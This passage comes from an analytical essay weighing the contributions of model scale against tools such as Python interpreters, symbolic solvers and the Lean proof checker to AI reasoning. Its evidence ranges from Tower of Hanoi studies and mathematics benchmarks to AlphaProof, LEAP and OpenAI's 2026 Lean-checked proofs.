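To show that the tool adds something, Lin and Xu imagine a box called a random oracle. It answers each new question with m random bits and gives the same answer whenever the question is repeated. Suppose a solution has to include the box's answer. The model with the tool can ask the box, but the text-only model has to guess. If the first produces the whole solution with probability p, the second produces it with probability

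q = p × 2^(−m)

With 256 bits and p = 0.5, q is about 4 × 10^(−78). Any threshold between q and p then puts the solution in one model's empirical support but not the other's.

The argument needs these assumptions:

- both systems use the same language model, with the same probabilities for everything except the tool's output
- the model with the tool has a reasonable chance of calling it and finishing the solution
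- the solution contains the tool's output, and that output is long
- the text-only model can do no better than guess the output

Outside constructed cases, a text-only model can usually do better than guess. Python multiplies numbers by known steps, which a model can also write out. Lin and Xu mention SHA-256, a widely used data-scrambling function, as a practical stand-in for the random oracle, but its procedure is public and a patient person could carry it out on paper.

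The start of the proof also establishes slightly less than the theorem claims. It shows that the model with the tool keeps some chance of writing any text-only solution, but that chance also has to stay above the threshold. A model that spends most of its attempts calling Python will write some text-only solutions less often, so its chance of writing them could fall below the threshold.

A tool can also enlarge the support without making the model more useful. A tool that returned pure noise would do this, because no model could guess the noise. A forecaster needs to know whether the added trajectories solve problems that the model couldn't otherwise solve with a reasonable amount of compute.

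### Facts in the weights and facts looked up

The theorem fits best when the model needs information it can't work out, such as the contents of a private file or a price that changed this morning. Lin and Xu extend it informally to search engines and databases. The harder a retrieved passage is to predict from the question, the less likely a model is to write it without a tool. This argument holds even if search results vary from day to day.

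A larger model can remember more facts from its training data, but its parameters can hold only so much information. In a directory of a billion people with random ten-digit phone numbers, for example, each number contains about 33 bits. A model that stores each parameter in 16 bits would need at least 2 billion parameters for the numbers alone, even if training packed them perfectly. A database could hold the numbers in about four gigabytes, and its owner could correct any of them without retraining a model.

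Most knowledge is easier to compress than phone numbers, because facts are related and a model can infer some from others. That may be why retrieving text helped so unevenly in the estimates by Davidson and colleagues. Lookup should help most with facts that are rare, recent or private.

### Fifteen discs

Lin and Xu's other argument, which they call token efficiency, holds even if the text-only model never has to guess. They group all the trajectories that carry out the same algorithm and ask whether any of them fits within a fixed token budget. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while describing every check in words takes more than ten million. For any budget, some problem size makes the written-out version too long while the program still fits.

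The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows the difference. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move 15 discs, we move the top 14 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the 14 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves. Fifteen take 32,767, and this program prints them all:

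```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n-1, start, goal, spare)
        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n-1, spare, start, goal)

hanoi(15, 0, 1, 2)
```

A model writing out the solution would need some 330,000 tokens, at about ten tokens a move. If errors were independent, it would also have to average fewer than one mistake in 47,000 moves to have even a 50% chance of getting every move right.

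The program saves tokens only if it doesn't return every move to the model. Lin and Xu count a tool's output against the token budget, so returning the full list would also use it up. Either the program has to save the moves in a file, or the question has to be one with a short answer, such as where disc 9 is after 20,000 moves.

A larger model can't shorten the list, although it may be able to take in more text. A model that handles a million tokens can fit the list for 16 discs, and one that handles two million can fit the list for 17. Scale helps more when a problem has a shortcut. A loop can add the whole numbers up to ten million, but a model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get the answer in a line. The token argument applies to a given algorithm, and a better model may find a different one.

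### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used the same puzzle and three others to look for the limits of reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought. Each puzzle could be made harder one step at a time. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World, the stacking test described earlier. In Checkers Jumping, pieces of two colours swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

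Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. They took 25 samples at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. The models couldn't run code.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond some size, both kinds scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write less, even though they had most of their token allowance left. In both puzzles where the models were given the algorithm and only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same size.

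*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objects that the Hanoi test measured how much a model was able or willing to write. At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not 13. Some models also cut their answers short on purpose, and one wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, well short of the limit, but suggests that they misjudged how much they could write.

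Limited output space doesn't explain the errors very well. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and in their reply Shojaee and colleagues say the first wrong move came at around move 40. Stopping early to save space would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it shouldn't cause an illegal move. Occasional random slips don't fully explain the pattern either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve. Removing the randomness from R1's choice of tokens reduced its success rate with eight discs from 18.2% to zero.

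Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study marked models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised paper, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model gave a few Hanoi moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, so it never had to write a long answer. It still had trouble with about eight discs or more. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and had most difficulty with four or five pairs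 in a three-seat boat. The study ran only ten trials of each puzzle size, but the results suggest that output length explains part of the Hanoi failures and that the difficulty of River Crossing depends more on how tightly the rules restrict the moves than on the number of people.

*LEAD* (2026) describes an even shorter format, in which the model sees only the current position and writes one move and the resulting position. The harness keeps track of the puzzle, so any success is partly due to ordinary software.

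*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) attributes the collapse partly to testing models without tools. Lawsen had asked several models to write a function in the Lua programming language to print the solution for 15 discs. Their answers were nearly always right and used under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy precisely. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) repeated Apple's tests with a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for storing intermediate results. It reports that reasoning models given suitable tools beat their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty.

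Shojaee and colleagues had left tools out deliberately. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model may reproduce a correct one from memory. They compare using code here to using software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. That is a good reason to ban tools in a study of reasoning. But the version with code matters for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, since people can run code in ordinary use.

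The dispute partly supports Marcus. The models could write the general rule as a program but couldn't apply it reliably without running code, even when the researchers gave them the rule. An interpreter fixed that weakness. The puzzles don't show whether the models could write a program for a problem with no familiar solution, which would be a better test of whether tools extend their reasoning.

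*The Deterministic Horizon*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for a more general limit. It reports that on tasks that need an exact chain of steps, leading models become less accurate as their explanations get longer, with a threshold at roughly 19 to 31 steps. That threshold can't be the same for every task, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct Hanoi moves in a row.

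### The same model with and without code

Mathematics competitions provide cleaner comparisons, because researchers can keep the model fixed and change only whether it may run code. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, list these scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition problems | 75.0% | 78.8% |
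| AMC 2023, a school competition | 45.2% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, a harder school competition | 8.1% | 25.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 18.8% |
| OlymMATH, olympiad-level problems | 3.4% | 18.4% |

Python hardly helped on MATH500, where the model already did well, but it more than quintupled the score on OlymMATH. These scores are averages over single attempts, so we can't tell whether Python let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before or just made it more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes.

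To separate these, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Bai, Min and colleagues gave a related base model up to many attempts at each problem, with and without an interpreter. Pass@k was higher with code on all four tests, including at large values of k. With many attempts, a version trained by reinforcement learning to use code solved fewer problems than the untrained model that had only been told it could use Python. The trained version's score also dropped sharply when they removed the interpreter. Testing a tool on a model trained to rely on it can therefore overstate the tool's value to a model trained to work without one.

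Lin and Xu ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B and up to 256 attempts. On 512 hard mathematics problems, the model with Python solved 82.0% and the text-only model 68.4%. The model with Python solved 79 problems that the text-only model never did, and failed on nine that the text-only model solved. It also did slightly better with eight attempts than the text-only model did with 256. But Lin and Xu had trained the model with Python by reinforcement learning and compared it with plain Qwen3-8B, so the interpreter doesn't account for the whole difference. On the AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each, the models differed at 256 attempts by two problems in one year and three in the other.

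Python seems to help these models with more than arithmetic. Lin and Xu asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how much each problem depended on computation. Even on the problems that relied most on abstract insight, the model scored about nine points higher with Python than without it. One problem asks which combinations of side lengths can form a polygon inside a circle of a given size. The model worked out an equation in ordinary text and then wrote a program to check all 10,000 cases. Bai, Min and colleagues found much smaller gains in geometry than in algebra, number theory or combinatorics, because a calculation doesn't help if the model has set up the figure wrongly.

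Longer reasoning can make up for a missing interpreter. In the study by Bai, Min and colleagues, a model trained to use code averaged 34.4% on three tests with about 1,700 tokens per answer, while a text-only reasoning model of similar size averaged 44.7% with about 13,800. The two models were trained differently, but the comparison suggests that, at this scale, extra reasoning could sometimes improve accuracy more than a tool would, though here it made answers about eight times as long.

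### Where solvers made things worse

Solvers should help most when a problem has clear rules and many possible answers. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares GPT-4o using chain of thought with GPT-4o translating each problem into a program for a solver.

| Test | Chain of thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 94.6% | 87.7% |
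| GSM8K worked backwards from the answer | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| GSM8K with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Zebra puzzles, matching people and houses to clues | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| EntailmentBank, drawing conclusions from scientific facts | 81.8% | 27.4% |

A Zebra puzzle with six houses and six features has about 10^17 possible arrangements. A solver can try a value, run into a contradiction and go back, while GPT-4o tended to reason straight ahead from the clues. On the hardest puzzles, using a solver raised GPT-4o's score from 8.9% to 62.1%. Even CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, averaged 35.2% with a solver, which beat GPT-4o's unaided reasoning.

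Performance dropped on EntailmentBank because its questions rely on facts that people leave unsaid. A reader knows without being told that if plants absorb carbon dioxide from the air, the air contains less of it, but a solver can use that fact only if the model writes it down. The prompt may also have contributed to the drop, since GPT-4o had no worked example to copy on EntailmentBank. On Zebra puzzles, adding a single example raised the score with the same solver language from 28.9% to 58.8%. The solver was unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from better translation.

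These results come from a 2024 model, and newer models probably translate better. They also reason better unaided, so they may need a solver only for larger puzzles. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* reports benefits from tools across several domains, so the EntailmentBank result isn't necessarily a fixed limit.

### What models do with the output

Models given the same interpreter can perform very differently. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues gave an interpreter to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on symbolic problems. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. Qwen3-8B revised failed attempts in 44% of its answers, while the other two models did so in fewer than 10% of theirs. Neither model size nor the tool can explain the gap, which leaves differences in training and design.

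*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that models often waste an interpreter by doing long calculations in text before writing any code, and by checking Python's arithmetic by hand afterward. Training against these habits cut token use by 30% to 50% and raised average accuracy by about 4 points in a large model and 8 in a small one. The small model's final score of 56.4% was almost the same as the 56.3% of another small model trained by reinforcement learning without tools, so much of its gain may have come from the extra training.

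Checking the code is still worthwhile. In the study by Bai, Min and colleagues, all the code ran without errors in 36% of wrong answers. A program that solves the wrong problem produces no error message, and the model may accept its output because it looks exact. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe a related failure on 1,679 competition problems where code helps but isn't enough. Even when models ran the right code, they used its output in place of an argument, so their solutions looked correct but lacked a proper justification, which a test that marks only the final answer would miss.

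Tools that handle images have the same problem. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models on five tests and found that a minority of runs accounted for most of the gain. In many others, the model ignored the tool's output or used it without a sensible plan. External records can also help, but unevenly. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) gave LLM players in a detective game a table of the remaining possibilities. It reports fewer unsupported conclusions overall, although GPT-4o-mini made wrong deductions at about the same rate as before.

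### The Grok 4 chart

The Grok 4 results that Marcus cites include a chart from xAI's launch of the model in July 2025. It shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, scored 44.4% with tools.

The tools were a Python interpreter and web access, and the score reflects the use of both. Only the interpreter supports his argument about symbolic tools. Web search mainly supplies facts, and can turn up a page that discusses the exam question. Many of the questions cover subjects such as biology and history, where Python is of little use. So the 13-point gain is an upper limit on what the interpreter added, unless the two tools interfered with each other. The further gain from Grok 4 Heavy came from more inference compute.

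The scores without tools are harder for Marcus to explain. When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored about 3% and o1 less than 10%, so Grok 4's unaided 25.4% was already a large advance. Scores without tools kept rising in 2026, as results published by Anthropic for two of its models show:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of what the model missed without tools |
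|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |

The gain from tools has shrunk in points, mainly because the newest model gets fewer questions wrong without them. In each case, tools cut the number of wrong answers by about a fifth. The companies used different tools and harnesses, so small differences between the rows mean little. But Mythos Preview scored much higher without tools than Grok 4 had with them nine months earlier.

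This is good evidence that models themselves have improved, but weaker evidence that scale was the reason, because training with tools can also raise a model's scores when it is tested without them. Humanity's Last Exam contains few questions that require thousands of exact steps. On tasks that do, a better model may still make too many mistakes to finish, so the gap between models with and without tools could stay wide there even as it closes on exams.

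## Mathematics: what the proof checker contributed

Mathematics offers the most direct comparison between scale and formal tools, because researchers have tried both on the same problems. Some systems write their proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically. Others write them in ordinary English, and people grade them.

A proof assistant such as Lean can help at three stages. While a system searches for a proof, Lean can show whether the latest step works and what remains to prove. During training, its checks can determine which attempts earn a reward. After a model has written a proof in English, a person or another model can translate it into Lean to check it. The first two uses can make a system better at finding proofs, while the third helps other people judge whether to believe the result. The claim that formal tools bring new abilities therefore depends mostly on the first two.

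### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, depended on Lean throughout. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, describes it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero, the company's game-playing program. Lean takes the place of the rules of the game. At each point, it displays the current goal, which is the statement still to be proved, and the available assumptions. A move is a short command called a tactic. The induction tactic, for example, replaces a claim about every whole number n with two smaller goals: the claim for zero, and the claim for n + 1 assuming that it holds for n. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how promising each position is. The search tries the best tactics, and Lean returns either new goals or an error. The proof is finished when no goals are left.

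Training needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the developers had a language model translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced millions of formal statements. AlphaProof practised on these and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Bad translations did little harm, because the system could still try to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants of each problem and trained on those.

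The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth, together earning a silver-medal score. According to Google DeepMind's account, quoted by Willison, people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof couldn't have learned this way without Lean, but it also needed a huge amount of practice and days of computation, which fits the view that scale and tools multiply each other's effects.

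### Gold medals in ordinary language

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved the first five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in English. Willison notes that neither model had tools or internet access, and that Lean would have counted as a tool. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the organisers had invited OpenAI to a Lean version of the contest, but OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

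The company Harmonic solved the same five problems in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Harmonic's system, Aristotle, as a model fine-tuned for proof search, combined with a tree search and a separate process for informal reasoning. Two different methods therefore reached the same score in the same contest, and the one without Lean had caught up within a year of AlphaProof's silver medal.

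This is awkward for Marcus, but it doesn't show that Lean played no part. Google said it had trained its model on additional "theorem-proving data" and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. Some of the theorem-proving data may have been in Lean. The models may also have done a lot of their own checking. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that such models often generate several solutions and choose the best, which it compares to letting several students confer before handing in one answer.

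Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that both golds provide little evidence of new abilities, because the problems happened to be either too easy or too hard. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates problems for difficulty. The five problems solved in 2025 rated between 5 and 25, but Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in an American contest that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The sixth problem, which was too hard for any system, rated 50, a level that only two others had reached since 2000. Epoch AI concludes that nobody could tell from this contest whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

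The models had one submission for each problem, and their five proofs had no logical gaps, even though they were in a form that no program could check for them. This suggests the models were reliable, which may be more useful to a forecaster than the medals, since much other work also requires judging whether an argument holds up.

The contest soon became too easy to separate the leading systems. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's Olympiad. A perfect score alone doesn't reveal a system's method, and in 2025 systems had already reached gold-medal scores both with and without Lean.

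### How an agent loop taught a general model to use Lean

Writing a proof in English and writing it in Lean turned out to be very different skills. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad-style problems, whose statements experts had translated into Lean by hand. Given 128 separate attempts at each problem, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proved six of the basic problems and one of the advanced ones in Lean. Expert graders had given an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.2% and 17.6% on the English versions with a single attempt.

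To test whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was failing because it couldn't find the proofs, Kung and colleagues gave it a correct English proof of each problem and asked it to translate it into Lean. The model solved no more problems than before, so the main obstacle on these problems was writing a long piece of Lean code without mistakes.

LEAP is a harness that breaks up the job. It works like this:

1. The model writes an English proof of the goal and translates it into Lean. If Lean reports errors, the model revises the code.
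2. If that fails, the model proposes some smaller results, called lemmas, and writes a Lean proof of the goal that takes the lemmas for granted. Lean checks that the goal really does follow from them.
3. Another call to a language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the original goal. If they aren't, the harness tries another plan.
4. The harness stores the lemmas and starts again on each of them. A lemma that appears in several plans needs only one proof.

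On the 2025 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates in which the median score was 2 out of 120, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone proved none of the 12 problems in 128 attempts each. With LEAP it proved all 12 in two runs. On the olympiad-style problems, the results were:

| System | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, trained specially for Lean, 128 attempts | 10.0% | 0% |
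| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, another harness, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 20% and 83% on the basic problems, depending on the harness. Changing the main model in the Numina harness raised the score from 43% to 77%, although the version with Claude also consulted Gemini. The score depended on both the model and the harness, so knowing only one of them would not have been enough to predict it.

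The loop also used more computation on some problems than a single attempt would, but more attempts can't explain the whole gain. With one initial attempt and up to 20 revisions guided by Lean's error messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 36.6% of the basic problems, compared with 20% in 128 fresh attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 did worse with revisions, falling from 10.0% to 6.6%. Both models received the same kind of feedback from the same checker, so the difference must lie in how well each could use it.

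Lean also can't check whether a plan is useful. Kung and colleagues removed the step that judges the lemmas, and LEAP failed in all eight runs on the Putnam problem that had taken it longest. In one run, it rewrote the goal using its definitions, reversed the change, and then proposed the original goal as a new lemma. Lean correctly accepted the reasoning, because a statement follows from itself, so the system needed the language model's judgement to detect the circularity.

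Other developers train models to use Lean. Ju and colleagues report that ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 with Lean tool calls and that it solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems. The principle is the same as in ByteDance's work with a Python interpreter, except that Lean decides whether an attempt succeeded. In the tests by Kung and colleagues, Aristotle solved nine problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 none, so special training wasn't enough for a perfect score. LEAP got a perfect score without any added training, but this doesn't prove that a model can do without such training, because Google may have used Lean when it trained Gemini.

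### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute included among its seven Millennium Prize Problems the question of whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the speed can grow without limit, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

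OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its system found the proof. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and on 1 September it assigned groups of agents running that model to every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the web, and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

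About 100 agents first solved a related problem, working for roughly 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down in the same way without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to share useful ideas between the groups, and switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through. The group that succeeded, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

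The system wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, though the internal model may cost more or less to run.

This looks like a success for scale, and for inference compute in particular. In the published account, Lean appears only after the agents had their proof. But the agents could run code, and OpenAI gives only examples of the tools they had, so we can't rule out that some of them ran Lean along the way. They also needed the harness that sorted them into groups and carried ideas between them. Nobody has published a run with the same model and fewer agents, or with the same number of agents and no communication, so we can't tell how much each part contributed.

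Credit for the result is also disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies seeing their work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If their notes did help in this way, the two mathematicians would deserve part of the credit.

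Lean's contribution to trust is much clearer. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result on the day it was announced. By contrast, Kung and colleagues recall that referees spent four years checking Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and were then only 99% certain it was correct. A computer-checked version took more than a decade.

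### What OpenAI's other results add

In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, whose authors knew the answers but hadn't published them. Its model wrote the proofs in English. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that at least five were probably right. OpenAI initially thought its proof of the second problem was likely correct too, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by others. The model could already do research-level mathematics without a final Lean check, but its developers could misjudge which proofs were correct.

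By August OpenAI was supplying a Lean proof with each result. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers problems ranging from the densest packing of spheres in high dimensions to the limits of error-correcting codes. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people prepared the papers with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean, so here too the Lean proof came after the discovery. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Its wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026) reads it as the limit for each problem. He also notes that OpenAI doesn't say how many other problems it spent money on without success. Even on his reading, the Navier–Stokes proof cost at least 3,000 times as much as any one of these ten.

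On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that some but not all of the 372 have Lean proofs, and that at the time hardly anyone had understood any of the arguments. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". Without Lean, mathematicians would have had little reason to trust such a proof until someone had worked through it.

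The table shows where Lean entered each system, as far as the developers have said.

| System | Lean in training | Lean during the search | How the finished proof was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Lean |
| OpenAI and Google at the 2025 Olympiad | Not stated | No | Human graders |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Lean |
| LEAP | None added; not stated for Gemini itself | Yes | Lean |
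| OpenAI's *Ten advances* | Not stated | Not mentioned | Lean |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run | Not stated | Not mentioned, but agents could run code | Lean |

### Marcus's objection

Marcus (2026) replied to the October release the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complaining that OpenAI said only that it had used the "same procedure" with an unreleased model. He asks whether the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean then verified it, or whether the process went back and forth between the two. He also asks how often the system failed and what data it was trained on. Without that information, he says, it is unclear whether the system is a real step towards general intelligence or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" with no use outside subjects where a program can check the answers. He had made a similar complaint about the 2025 gold medals in *DeepMind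 and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, where he noted how little either company had disclosed.

Evidence from other releases suggests that OpenAI's models can find proofs without Lean correcting them step by step. OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes run in some detail a month earlier, and in both that account and the one for the ten results, Lean was used after the argument had been found. If the system behind the October results had needed Lean's corrections to find proofs, each result should have come with a Lean proof, and many didn't. The gold medals of 2025 and the First Proof attempts also show that OpenAI's models could write correct proofs in English. The results also span many areas of mathematics. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration critical of the AI companies, which Tao published on his blog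 in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Even they said that language models could now solve major open problems in many fields of the subject.

But the reply doesn't address Marcus's questions about training, and we can't tell from any of these accounts whether OpenAI used Lean to reward its models. In February, OpenAI researcher James Lee said that a main aim in training the model used for First Proof was to make its thinking more rigorous, but he didn't say what judged the rigour. Lean would be an obvious choice because it can check proofs continuously and won't accept one with a gap, however persuasive the proof is. Another language model or people could also have graded the proofs. If Lean supplied the rewards, we couldn't see its contribution from the tools the agents used in September.

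He is also right about the failure rate. We know roughly which problems OpenAI attempted in the Navier–Stokes run (all the open Millennium problems and a few others), but it moved agents off most of them early. We don't know how many problems the company tried for the ten results or the 372.

A laboratory could settle much of this by training two copies of a model, giving only one of them rewards from Lean, and comparing the proofs they write in English. If the copy without Lean did nearly as well, that would suggest most of the improvement came from computation and other training. If it did much worse, forecasters should expect slower progress in subjects that have no exact checker.

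### Does the Lean proof match the English one?

Translating mathematics into Lean by machine is called autoformalization. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, warn that a successful Lean check doesn't show that the original English proof is right. Lean checks whether the code proves the stated theorem, not whether it follows the English argument, so a model that runs into an error in the English proof can prove the theorem another way.

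In one example, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the check had passed might think the false proof was sound.

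Bastounis and colleagues found two similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one, the English paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest results in Lean use five. The Lean result is therefore weaker, but it is still strong enough for the proof because the functions involved are infinitely differentiable. In the other, the English paper and the Lean code use different arguments to reach different bounds on the effect of pressure.

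Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. Mathematical text can be ambiguous, and in the worst case, they say, resolving the ambiguity is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and which no computer can solve. This rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its translation, as they did. GPT-6 Astra helped by confirming each of the two mismatches in under four minutes, once they had told it where to look.

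The Lean proof is a complete argument in its own right, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that it shows the theorem is correct. A mistake in the English version would therefore not undermine the result that the fluid can break down. Readers do have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. As Ju and colleagues explain, that means checking the main statement and the definitions it relies on, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

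The code also mustn't assume what it is supposed to prove. *Small undecidable groups and unrecognizable 4-manifolds* (2026) describes a case where this happened temporarily. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro wrote the informal proof of one of the paper's theorems, and Codex built a Lean outline that took five unproved statements as axioms. Lean accepted the proof at that stage, but an audit would have found the five gaps. Codex later removed the axioms, and a final audit found that the 28,000 lines of code relied only on Lean's standard principles.

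The English proof still matters because mathematicians read proofs to learn methods, and may reuse a lemma that Lean never checked in the form they read. The mismatches also show that GPT-6 Astra did some mathematics of its own during those 17 hours, including a different argument about pressure. Ju and colleagues saw this on a larger scale when their system solved an open problem in algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. One agent found an English proof using a search engine covering 13.6 million mathematical statements, and another wrote the Lean version, filling gaps in both the proof and the papers it cited. Making Lean useful for new research therefore takes a model that is good at mathematics, and Lean existed for years before models were good enough.

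### The four-dimensional Poincaré result

An OpenAI result from December 2026 shows how much these distinctions matter in practice. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says that any smooth space that can be continuously stretched and bent to match the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. On 4 December, OpenAI posted six papers in which an internal model disproves the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

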